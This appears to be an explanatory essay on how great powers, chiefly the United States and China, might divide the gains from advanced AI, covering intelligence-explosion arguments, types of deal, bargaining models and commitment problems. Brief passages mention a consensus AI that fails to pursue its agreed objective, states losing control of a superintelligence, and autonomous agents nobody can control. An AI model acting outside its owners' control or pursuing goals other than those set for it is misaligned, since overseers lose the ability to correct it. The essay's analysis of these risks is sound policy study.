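# Dividing the Gains from Advanced AI between Great Powers: Separate Shares or One Shared AI

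## What the powers would be dividing, and the kinds of deal on offer

Proposals to divide the gains from advanced AI describe a bargain that great powers would make before anyone knows which of them will come out ahead. Agreeing on who gets what would give them less reason to race to take everything. A great power here means a state strong enough that no other state or body can force it to keep its agreements, which in practice means mainly the United States and China. The bargain concerns transformative AI, which would affect wealth and power at least as much as the industrial revolution did, or, in more extreme versions, superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The two sides might share the income, keep separate AIs of equal strength, split up territory, run one project together, or build a single AI around terms that both accept.

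No such bargain exists, so most of the evidence on how one would work is argument, models and historical analogy.

### Why there might be anything to divide

Great powers signed no treaty to divide the gains from electricity or the internet. Firms and countries traded, copied one another and grew at different speeds. The case for treating AI differently rests on two claims about how it might develop, and a reader who rejects both has little reason to want such a deal.

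AI could set off an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that capabilities rise by many years' worth of normal progress in a short time. This would happen through a feedback loop in which a developer uses its AI systems as researchers, they find better ways to build AI, and the improved systems do the next round of research. Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose that each doubling of total past research effort multiplies the output of the AI workforce by 2 to the power r. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, each takes the same time, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

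That calculation leaves out everything research needs besides thinking, which is the source of much of the doubt. Testing ideas takes compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. A million AI researchers with the same data centres as before would spend much of their time waiting to use them, and new chip factories and power stations take years to build. A sceptic can accept that AI will do most AI research and still expect progress to be fast but not explosive.

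The other claim is that an intelligence explosion might turn a small head start into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others for good. If AI systems made years of progress in a few months, a leader with that much of a head start could have considerably more advanced military and industrial technology than its rival. The leader might then disable the rival's weapons, or outgrow the rival until resistance became hopeless.

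An explosion in software would make a decisive advantage easier to imagine, but it would not give anyone that advantage by itself. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can threaten terrible damage with the few that survive an attack, so the leader would need to be nearly certain of stopping almost all of them. The rival could also steal the leader's models, copy its methods, or attack its data centres before the lead became decisive. The leader would still need factories to build its weapons, however good the designs.

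The two governments need not be certain of any of this to make a deal, but both must take the danger of losing seriously enough to give up some chance of winning. The central example in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, is an agreement between the United States and China on a fixed division of future resources, made while neither knows which of them would otherwise gain a decisive advantage. The example assumes that both expect one side to gain that advantage if they make no deal, and that they agree on the odds. These are strong assumptions, and neither government has said that they are true.

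Governments' expectations about whether one power will win decisively matter because they set the disagreement point, which is what each party expects to get without a deal. Governments that expect no decisive winner expect the present competition to continue if there is no deal, and ordinary trade agreements may serve them well enough. Governments that do expect one face a gamble between nearly everything and very little, so a cautious power could prefer a guaranteed share. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that every party prefers to its disagreement point.

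By the same reasoning, the offer has to come while the outcome is open, because a power that has already pulled far ahead has little to gain from sharing. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, however, describes a widely held view that people should put off long-lasting commitments until they understand the world after an intelligence explosion and have reflected on their values. Both considerations have force. Other proposals would halt the development of superintelligence altogether, so there would be nothing to divide yet.

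### What a deal can split

"Sharing the gains" can mean at least three things, and a party could do well on one of them and badly on the others.

Income is the simplest thing to divide, whether as money from AI or as the services that AI provides. Control over AI systems means the power to instruct them, change their training or switch them off. Territory and resources cover land, markets, raw materials and, in the more speculative proposals, space. The Forethought essay's examples of future property include permits to capture part of the Sun's energy and fractional titles to stars.

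Suppose that China received 40 per cent of the profits of American AI companies. It would be richer, but it would have no say in what the AI did and no obvious way to collect if Washington stopped paying. If it instead received no money but kept an AI as strong as the American one, it could earn its own income and defend what it had. Control of AI therefore tends to bring income and land with it, while income and land are only as safe as their owner's means of protecting them.

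The proposals fall into five types, which differ above all in who ends up holding the AI.

| Type of deal | Who holds the AI | What the parties share | Who could break it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income-sharing deal | The leader alone | Money, ownership stakes or access to the AI | The leader, by stopping payments or cutting off access; a recipient, by building a rival AI after promising not to |
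| Parity deal | Each power holds its own | A limit: all stay at roughly equal strength | Any power, by secretly pulling ahead |
| Territorial deal | Usually each power holds its own | Exclusive control of regions, markets or parts of space | Any power strong enough to enter another's portion |
| Joint project | One organisation that several states own and govern | Decisions, and whatever the project produces | The host state, by seizing the data centres; any member, by running a secret project of its own |
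| Consensus AI | No party alone; one AI replaces the separate ones | The objective or treaty that the AI pursues | A party that tampers with the AI or builds another; the AI itself, if it does not pursue the agreed objective |

The consensus AI depends most on alignment, which means that an AI pursues the goals its designers or owners intended. Every deal in the table needs some alignment, since the powers cannot carry out a bargain through a system that nobody controls. But a parity deal could survive a fault in one side's system if that side noticed and repaired it. If a single AI were in charge, there might be no other system able to correct its faults.

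A treaty-enforcing AI would have the narrower role of detecting and stopping breaches of a deal, while the powers kept running their own affairs with their own AIs. It could be added to almost any of the other arrangements. Forethought's example already combines two types of deal, since the two powers divide future resources and also install automated systems to monitor and enforce the division. Real negotiators would probably mix the types as well. For instance, a joint project could pay dividends to states outside it, and a territorial deal might last only while the neighbours stayed equally strong.

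### Stability and incentives

To compare these arrangements one needs to know how each would behave over time, and two properties do most of the work.

A deal is stable if each party still wants to comply after circumstances change. Two governments that each see an even chance of winning might gladly accept half. But if one of them makes a breakthrough three years later and concludes that it could take nearly everything, breaking the deal becomes far more attractive. If both sides can foresee this, the weaker one may refuse to sign. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides want the deal now, but it fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to.

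States often keep inconvenient agreements because breaking them brings sanctions and damages their reputation. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* argues that these threats would do little to deter a power that could gain a decisive advantage by reneging. One modest remedy it discusses is to give the deal an expiry date or limit it to certain kinds of resources. This reduces the reward for cheating but leaves more of the future unsettled.

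A deal creates incentives both before and after it is signed. If each side's share depends on its strength at signing, every side has a reason to build AI as fast as it can beforehand. The prospect of a deal would then speed up the race it was supposed to prevent. An equal split removes that reason, but the stronger side may never agree to it.

Once a deal is signed, its effects depend on what the parties share. A leader that must hand over half its AI income pays the full cost of further development but keeps only half the return, so it may invest less or hide some of its income. People who think AI is moving too fast might welcome the lower investment. The recipients could spend the payments on a competing AI.

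A deal can do well on one property and badly on the other. If shares match the parties' actual strength, the deal may be quite stable, because nobody expects to do much better by breaking it. But the scramble to be strong by signing day may still have been dangerous.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The terms of any deal would depend on who is ahead and by how much, or at least on what each government believes about that. A government that thinks it leads by years will expect to win and want most of the gains. Its rival will refuse those terms if it thinks the gap is only months.

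American officials say the United States is ahead in AI, but they don't say by how long. After the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said China was "probably many years behind" in chips. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200, a second-tier chip from the American designer Nvidia. Bessent said that they were ordering few while China tried to build its own supply.

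This is a claim about hardware from an official defending export controls. The lag between the best Chinese models and the best American ones could be much shorter, because a laboratory with poorer chips can use more of them, learn from published methods, or rent better chips in data centres abroad. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals on 16 November, three days before President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

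The two rivals have also held talks on AI. Their governments held the first meeting of an official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, where they exchanged views on AI's risks and governance, according to China's State Council. Trump and Xi revived the idea of a dialogue at their summit in May 2026. Bessent spoke then of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

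The September agreement came out of trade negotiations. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's Commerce Ministry said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks for their countries, would establish the dialogue within the existing trade mechanism and had already held a first session. The two official texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, are short and nearly identical. Under them, the governments will exchange views on risks and benefits, hold another exchange in or by November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text calls this the "Super Intelligence" Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general rather than the stricter meaning of superintelligence given above.

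Bessent has since described a somewhat wider agenda. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, it could include responses to autonomous AI agents that nobody can control and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities. In a speech on 10 November, he added methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

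It is unclear whether officials held the separate session due by the end of November. The public information comes from the leaders' meeting on 19 November, where Xi called for joint work against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced the next day that the two would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details. Bessent said more specifically that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither government has explained how that would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

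None of the AI terms announced in September or November divides the gains. They give neither side a share of the other's income, a say over its systems, or a claim to territory or resources. Some government may have proposed such a division at some point. But these two have mostly discussed protection against dangers that would hurt both, which a power can want while still hoping to win. Bessent made the same distinction when he said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition.

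Britain's plan is broader but also concerns rules. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "pact" on common AI standards at its Manchester summit in November 2027. He would need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what form the pact would take, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, an article in the Greek outlet Enikos that relays Politico's reporting.

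## How much each side gains from a deal

A government that agrees to share the future gives up its chance of controlling all of it. Whether that is a good trade depends mostly on its odds of winning and on how much it would value the second half of the world's power and resources compared with the first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a state would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* models this idea numerically.

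### An even race

In the model, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources today. If they make no deal, the winner will hold 10,000 units and the loser 1.

The essay assumes that each government cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The value of r units is log10(r), which makes 10,000 units worth 4 and a single unit worth 0. At even odds, the race is therefore worth 2 on average, the same as having 100 units for certain, while an even split would give each side 5,000.

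The gamble is worth so little because 5,000 units already have a value of 3.7 on this scale. Winning would add only 0.3, while losing would take away all 3.7.

Today's 10 units don't affect the calculation, because somebody is bound to win and so neither side can keep what it has now. The result does depend heavily on how much the loser keeps. If the loser kept 100 units rather than 1, the race would be worth 1,000 certain units to each side instead of 100, which is still well short of 5,000.

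### When one side is ahead

Suppose the first power wins with probability p. The race is then worth 4p to it, the same as 10^(4p) units received for certain. Dividing by the 10,000 units available gives the smallest share it would accept, 10^(−4(1−p)). Its rival wins with probability 1−p, so the rival's smallest acceptable share is 10^(−4p). The bargaining range for the first power's share runs from 10^(−4(1−p)) to 1 − 10^(−4p).

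An even split lies inside this range whenever neither side's minimum is above one half. That holds for any p between about 0.08 and 0.92.

The table also shows the surplus, which is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets just enough to make it indifferent between making a deal and racing. The Nash solution column uses a rule, explained below, for choosing one split from the range.

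| First power's chance of winning | Least share it would accept | Least share its rival would accept | Its share under the Nash solution | Surplus (units, rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1% | 50% | 9,800 |
| 80% | 16% | 0.06% | 78% | 8,410 |
| 90% | 40% | 0.03% | 88% | 6,020 |
| 95% | 63% | 0.02% | 94% | 3,690 |
| 99% | 91% | 0.01% | 98% | 880 |

Some of these figures are hard to believe. In the second row, a power with an 80 per cent chance of winning everything would settle for 16 per cent. No government is likely to offer that, and the figure follows directly from the logarithmic scale. The model is more useful for arguing that some acceptable deal exists than for predicting its terms.

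### Which split they would choose

When the range is wide, the two sides can disagree over many possible splits. The best-known rule for picking one is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It is the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, with each side's gain measured from its disagreement point.

With a share s for the first power, its gain is 4(1−p) + log10(s), and its rival's gain is 4p + log10(1−s). At p = 0.8 the product to maximise is

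(0.8 + log10 s) × (3.2 + log10(1−s)).

The maximum is at s ≈ 0.78, so the stronger side gets about 78 per cent.

Another sensible rule, under which each side first takes its minimum and they then halve the surplus, would give the stronger power about 58 per cent instead. Both powers would much prefer either split to a race, but the stronger one has reason to call the first rule fair and the weaker one to prefer the second. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* discusses how such disagreements about fairness can make bargaining fail. In its example, one party makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide some territory, and the other refuses because it has committed itself to rejecting offers it considers unfair. They go to war, even though both would have preferred many of the possible divisions.

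The same article argues that ignorance gives early negotiators an advantage. If neither party can tell which arrangement will favour it, they have less to fight over, but they still know that conflict would be bad for both.

The Nash shares in the table are also close to each side's chance of winning, especially when one side is far ahead. A power that raised its chance from 80 to 90 per cent before the talks would raise its share from about 78 to 88 per cent, so it has a reason to keep racing until the deal is signed.

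### If the powers are not cautious

The gains so far come from risk aversion. Now suppose both states value resources linearly, so that 10,000 units are worth twice as much as 5,000. If we ignore the loser's single unit, a power with a 60 per cent chance of winning will accept no less than 60 per cent of the resources, and its rival will accept no less than 40 per cent. The only split both will accept is 60–40, which matches their chances of winning, and neither gains anything from it.

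Real states probably lie somewhere between the two cases. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a treaty enforced through tamper-resistant AI chips. They set the value of losing at 0 and the value of the cooperative outcome at 1, and take 1.5 as a reasonable upper figure for the value of winning. In their view, winning would be worth between 2 and 10 to a linear state, depending on how much it expected to get by cooperating, and close to 1 to a state that mostly wanted to keep its current position.

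On their scale, the logarithmic model makes winning worth only 1.08 times as much as an even split, so a favourite would accept half with up to a 92 per cent chance of winning. If winning were worth 1.5 and the race were perfectly safe, it would accept half only with a chance of up to 67 per cent. If winning were worth 2, that limit would fall to 50 per cent. Different assumptions about this value could explain most of the disagreement about whether a deal is worth having, and nobody has measured it for any government.

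### What a dangerous race adds

Racing may also be dangerous in itself. Suppose that a race destroys everything with probability d, and that a deal removes this danger. A linear power's expected share from racing falls to p(1−d), and its rival's falls to (1−p)(1−d). Both will now accept any deal that gives the first power a share between p(1−d) and 1 − (1−p)(1−d), a range of width d. With p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, the range runs from 48 to 68 per cent, so even risk-neutral powers can agree on an equal split.

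In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give reasons to expect d to be large exactly when winning would be valuable. The usual argument for racing assumes that superintelligence could overwhelm another great power's military, including its nuclear deterrent. But a rival that believed this might attack the project before it was finished. A system that powerful would also endanger the state that built it if that state lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to learn how to control it.

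One analysis concludes that the powers face a trust dilemma. In its illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A power that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. A power therefore does better by racing than by holding back only if its rival races.

However, the danger alone does not deter anybody. In another example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so a government concerned with its own survival would go ahead.

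Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stronger version of this point. Once a race is under way, each side expects to suffer the catastrophe no matter which side causes it. The expected loss is therefore the same whether a side moves first or waits, so it does not affect the choice. In this model, a larger catastrophe does not slow the race and only increases the number of cases in which the powers go ahead even though the expected result is bad. Tan's two proposed remedies are to share enough of the prize with whoever comes second and to make the developer liable for the damage.

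Tan's result is consistent with the wider bargaining range. A shared danger gives the powers more to gain from an agreement, but without one, each may still race. Tan's model also assumes that the second mover gets almost nothing, and a division of the gains would change that.

A deal widens the range of splits both sides would accept only to the extent that it reduces the danger. If the powers kept building AI under the deal and a risk e remained, the width of the range would fall from d, the risk without a deal, to (d−e)/(1−e). A deal that cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent would produce a range of about 11 percentage points rather than 20.

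The size of the risk is disputed. Aarne and Petrie use 10 per cent as a lower bound for an uncoordinated race, based partly on a survey of machine learning researchers. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use 15 per cent, also citing surveys, and warn of considerable uncertainty. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, starts from an illustrative scenario in which the risk is 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent if the government caps the risk each company may take. If a deal between two linear powers cut the risk by that much, the range of splits both would accept would be 58 percentage points wide, but a government that put the risk at 2 per cent would see almost no room for a bargain.

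### Signing early or waiting

According to the Forethought essay, both powers should want to sign as early as possible. The surplus in the table is largest at even odds and disappears as the leader becomes known. If both sides use all the information they have, their best estimate of tomorrow's odds is today's odds. But a move away from even odds reduces the surplus by more than an equal move back would increase it, so the surplus shrinks on average from any starting point.

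For example, suppose the first power has an 80 per cent chance today, and next year's news will move that chance to either 95 or 65 per cent with equal probability. The surplus today is about 8,410 units. Next year it will be either 3,690 or 9,580, for an average of about 6,630.

The favourite may still prefer to wait. If the two sides always split the surplus equally, it would get 58 per cent today, and either 82 or 52 per cent next year. Even a risk-averse favourite would rather wait, because next year's uncertain terms are worth as much to it as a certain 65 per cent. Waiting is worth only about 30 per cent to its rival, so the rival can offer the favourite between 65 and 70 per cent now, and both will do better than by waiting.

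This depends on both sides receiving the same news. A government that secretly knows it is about to make a breakthrough will hold out for better terms. If its rival suddenly offers a generous split, a government may wonder whether the rival has just learned that it is falling behind. Private information like this could delay a deal that the parties would sign at once in the simple model.

The case for waiting depends on the risk of regret, and the essay distinguishes two kinds. One is regret over a reasonable decision that brought no benefit, such as insuring a house that never burns down. The other, which is worse, is regret over a decision that was poorly reasoned from the start. A party might sell its claim to future resources because it could not imagine what to do with them, and later think of many uses. The essay cites the vouchers for shares of national wealth that the Russian government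 gave its citizens in the 1990s. Most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. In a deal between great powers, the government of the day would also be signing for later generations who had no say.

Some safeguards would let the parties sign early without settling everything. They could include a clause that voids the deal if a future AI model, agreed on in advance, finds that they badly misjudged the terms. They could also limit the first agreement to resources likely to be useful within 20 years and negotiate the rest later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But both sides may race to be strong by the time of the review.

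A cap on how much the parties can commit looks more promising, at least between powers as risk-averse as those in the model. Suppose they divide only a tenth of the 10,000 units equally and leave the rest to the winner. The loser would still have 500 units, provided the winner honoured the deal. If each side were equally likely to win, its position would be worth about 2,180 guaranteed units, compared with 100 for an unrestricted race and 5,000 for a full even split. On the logarithmic scale, committing a tenth of the resources would therefore capture almost four fifths of the gain from a full deal. A small guaranteed minimum is this valuable because the model's powers fear ending up with almost nothing.

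In a comment on Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), the forum post that announced the essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties could go further by agreeing now on general principles of exchange and trusting wiser people in future to work out fair terms. This would avoid many early mistakes, but it may not reassure cautious governments, which want the deal precisely because they do not trust whoever wins. On LessWrong's copy of the post, one commenter argued that some kinds of agents might not need detailed deals in advance because they would compensate the losers afterwards, much as if everybody had bought insurance. The commenter conceded that not every agent may be capable of this when it first matters.

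### Where the assumptions matter

Suppose Washington puts its own chance of winning at 80 per cent and Beijing puts its own at 70. With logarithmic values, Washington wants at least 16 per cent of the total and Beijing at least 6, so they can easily agree. With linear values and the same beliefs, they would demand 150 per cent between them, and a deal would be possible only if they thought a race had at least a one in three chance of destroying everything. Risk-averse powers could agree on an even split even if each was 92 per cent sure of winning. Confidence is easy to find; for example, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States leads and will continue to.

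A state is also not a single cautious person, which Roussel and colleagues list among the limits of their own model. An American administration, they note, faces elections at home every four years while it competes abroad. A leader might gain glory from a victory while the public suffers most of the harm from a defeat, which would make the government bolder than its citizens. On the other hand, Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of a superintelligence could overpower their own country's institutions. If they are right, a national victory may be worth much less than the 10,000 units to most citizens.

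Concern for relative position is a more serious problem for the case for a deal. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on the AI Prospects blog, argues that enormous growth should make powers less greedy. If total resources grew a thousandfold, a power that kept a half share would gain 3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, while one that went from half to 90 per cent would gain only 3.26. But the essay acknowledges that people also want status and power over others, and growth does not give everyone more of either.

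If each power cared only about the difference between its resources and its rival's, one side's gain would always be the other's loss, so no deal could benefit both. Even a chance of mutual destruction would not make a deal worthwhile, because such powers would count it as a draw. If each linear power instead treats every unit its rival gains as a loss of half a unit, the 20-point range from the earlier example shrinks to less than 7 points. But a power that wants to avoid domination much more than it wants to dominate can still gain from a deal. Katzke and Futerman assume that states are defensive in this way.

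The last assumption, that the winner takes nearly everything, may be wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises the possibility that superintelligence will develop slowly enough for states to adapt. A less decisive victory would leave less risk to insure against, so a risk-averse power would want a larger share from a deal. If the loser of an even race kept a tenth of all resources, such a power would want at least 30 per cent rather than 1 per cent. If the loser kept three tenths, the power would want at least 46 per cent, and only splits between 46 and 54 per cent would suit both sides.

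A less decisive victory also makes racing less tempting. Roussel and colleagues model a choice between racing and pausing, in which a pause removes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the winner takes everything and the rivals are evenly matched, their formula implies that a power will match its rival's pause only if it considers the catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. This assumes the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty they plot. If the winner's advantage is 70 per cent as large, the figure falls to 0.8. So the powers might find restraint easier when they have less reason to divide the gains.

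## Why an agreed division may not hold

Two powers can fight over a division even when both would gain from it. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why this happens even when leaders are sensible and weigh the losses from fighting. Much of his reasoning about war also applies to any contest that wastes resources, including a reckless AI race.

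### Why sensible states fight

Whatever two sides end up with after a war, they could have agreed on the same split beforehand and avoided the damage of fighting. Suppose each has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1, and fighting does 0.1 of damage to each. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each side on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 0.4. Many familiar explanations of war, such as the absence of a world government or the hope of a profitable victory, don't explain why the two sides fail to agree on such a split, so Fearon looked for explanations that do.

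One reason is private information. Each government knows more than its rival about its own strength and willingness to fight, and it has a reason to exaggerate both to get better terms. Suppose the first power knows only that its rival's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Demanding half would guarantee peace, but the first power does slightly better on average by demanding 0.55, even though there is then a one-in-four chance that the rival's cost is low enough for it to fight. The rival can't solve this by announcing that its cost is low, since a rival with a high cost would make the same announcement. In Fearon's version of this game, such announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war.

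A state that offers proof gives up some of its advantage. If it explains how it would win a war, its plan is less likely to work. Similarly, a government that demonstrated how well its secret AI model could break into computer systems would help its rival repair them.

Fearon also considered stakes that nobody can divide, such as a throne. Control over the most powerful AI might look like one, since two rivals can't both have final authority over it. He doubted that such stakes explained many wars, because states can usually add money to a deal, make concessions on other issues or take turns.

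In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that indivisible stakes are a kind of commitment problem. If a war would give each side an even chance of the prize, both would prefer to toss a coin for it and avoid the destruction. But the loser of the toss would still have an army and no reason to accept the result.

Commitment problems can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. Powell thought they explained some conflicts better than private information does. In many long civil wars, fighting continues for years after each side has learned how strong its opponents are. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what would satisfy Hitler, but it went to war after becoming more confident that it was unwilling to meet his demands. More information about a rival's AI programme might therefore make a deal harder to keep if it shows that the rival is about to pull ahead.

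### When one side is about to fall behind

Suppose a power has a 0.5 chance of winning a fight with its rival today but expects that chance to fall to 0.1 next year as the rival's AI improves. Each side still loses 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, whoever wins.

For the declining power, fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, while fighting next year would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. If it waits, the leader could offer it nothing next year and it would have no better option than to accept, so waiting is also worth 0. Even if the two sides equally shared what they saved by avoiding a war next year, the declining power would get only 0.1.

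The leader would also prefer to avoid a war. It could promise the declining power 0.45 next year and keep 0.55 for itself, which is more than the 0.4 it can expect from fighting today. But once the leader has pulled ahead, it can take the remaining 0.45 by breaking the promise, and the declining power will have nothing to gain by fighting back. The declining power can foresee this, so it attacks now.

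To keep the peace, the leader would have to hand over at least 0.4 of the prize today, in a form that it can't take back when it is stronger. This may be impossible if the prize is income that arrives over many years. If AI brought in the same income in each of the next 20 years, giving away all of the first year's income would transfer only 0.05 of the prize.

The leader in AI could instead transfer some of the sources of its strength, such as chips or copies of its models. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains, so that those others had less reason to attack. In the example, though, the leader would have to bring the other side's chance of winning next year back up to at least 0.4, even if the two sides shared the savings from peace equally. Few governments would willingly give a rival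 that much military power.

The declining power attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, not because it expects an invasion. It may fear those terms even if it thinks the leader's intentions are ordinary. Before the First World War, German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise, and a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push harder there whatever it had intended. Fearon thought this fear made Berlin more willing to risk a war, but was not enough to cause the war.

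Powell worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Bargaining breaks down if one side's strength grows by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides would save by not fighting. If both states are patient and a war destroys a fraction d of the prize, a shift of Δ in the odds leads to war when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the odds of winning is enough to break an agreed division. If the war would destroy more than a third, no shift is enough for two states that start with even odds, because their odds can't move by more than 50 points.

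A nuclear war would probably destroy far more than a third. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon also argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. The attacker would have to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at once, with a plan it could never test. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by much richer countries. If he is right, advances in AI would shift the odds less than in the example and fighting would destroy much more, both of which make a preventive war less likely.

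*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that they would be unlikely to go to war with a nuclear power over research that looked harmless.

But a government acts on what it believes, as Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. If it is convinced that it will soon lose its nuclear deterrent, it may attack even if it is wrong. It could also choose something much less destructive than a war, such as covert sabotage. By Powell's formula, an attack that destroyed only 5 per cent of the prize would need a shift of just over 5 points. Sabotage would need a larger shift than that, because the formula assumes that the attack settles the contest for good, and sabotage rarely does.

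Uncertainty about the future makes peace easier to keep. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive advantage over them. It concludes that this would be hard if they were sure that the United States would gain such an advantage and wanted to abuse it, but much more feasible if they had doubts.

In the worked example, the leader promises half the prize next year, and everyone expects it to keep this promise if the odds stay even. If the other side is certain to fall behind, it will wait only if it thinks the leader is at least 80 per cent likely to keep its word afterwards. If it thinks it has an even chance of falling behind, 60 per cent is enough. If it thinks the chance is one in five, it will wait even if it does not trust the leader at all.

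A deal that is good for a country may still be bad for its rulers. In another of Powell's models, victory in war helps the ruling faction stay in power. Suppose this faction gets 80 per cent of the country's resources while it rules and 20 per cent after losing power. It has an even chance of keeping power under a peaceful settlement, but would be certain to keep it after a victory. The country has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the prize.

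Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the faction. The other country would concede at most 0.6 for peace, and the faction could expect to get half, or 0.3. The faction would therefore choose war, although its country would get 0.6 from the settlement and only 0.4 on average from fighting. Leaders could reject a fair division for the same reason if they expected that winning an AI race would entrench them at home.

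### When repetition keeps a deal alive

States keep many agreements that nobody can enforce, because they expect to go on dealing with each other. The standard model of this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a side gains by breaking the deal whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it.

Let T be what a side gets in a round when it breaks the deal and the other side complies. Let R be what each gets when both comply, and P what each gets when neither does. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the worth of a gain in the next round relative to the same gain now. Both sides follow what the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls the grim strategy, in which each side complies until the other breaks the deal and then never complies again.

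Complying forever is worth R/(1−δ). Breaking the deal is worth T in the first round and P in every later one, or T + δP/(1−δ). Each side will therefore comply if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 1, R = 0.5 and P = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. A government would keep the deal even if it valued next year's gains at little more than half of this year's. If returning to a race were less harmful, with P at 0.4, the threshold would rise to 0.83, so this kind of deal is most secure when both sides expect a race to be very bad for them.

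This calculation assumes that the victim of a breach can still punish it. If a single breach is decisive, the side that commits it gets 1 in that round and every later one. However patient that side is, breaking the deal is then worth 1/(1−δ), twice the 0.5/(1−δ) from complying.

Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than have a gunfight. Neither can deter a shot in the back by threatening to retaliate, because he would already be dead.

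Real attempts to gain a decisive advantage might fail. Suppose an attempt succeeds permanently with probability q, and otherwise leaves both sides with 0.05 in every round. A risk-neutral power will comply only if q is below about 47 per cent, however patient it is. On the logarithmic scale used earlier for cautious powers, that limit rises to about 77 per cent. If q is between these two limits, a cautious power may therefore comply when even a very patient risk-neutral power would not.

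There may also be no division that both sides would keep if striking first gives an advantage. Suppose the whole prize is worth 1, and each side would have a 70 per cent chance of winning it by attacking first but would lose 0.1 in the fighting. Attacking would then be worth 0.6 to each side, so the two would need a total of 1.2 to stay peaceful, which is more than the whole prize. Powell treats this as another case of shifting power, because a state that decides to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first.

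Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages had often been large enough that one side would always want to attack. In July 1914, European leaders thought it very important to strike first, but they did not conclude that advantages were that large, since they had been living at peace with the same weapons. This precedent is less reassuring about superintelligence, because no government has lived with it.

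### Growing in small steps

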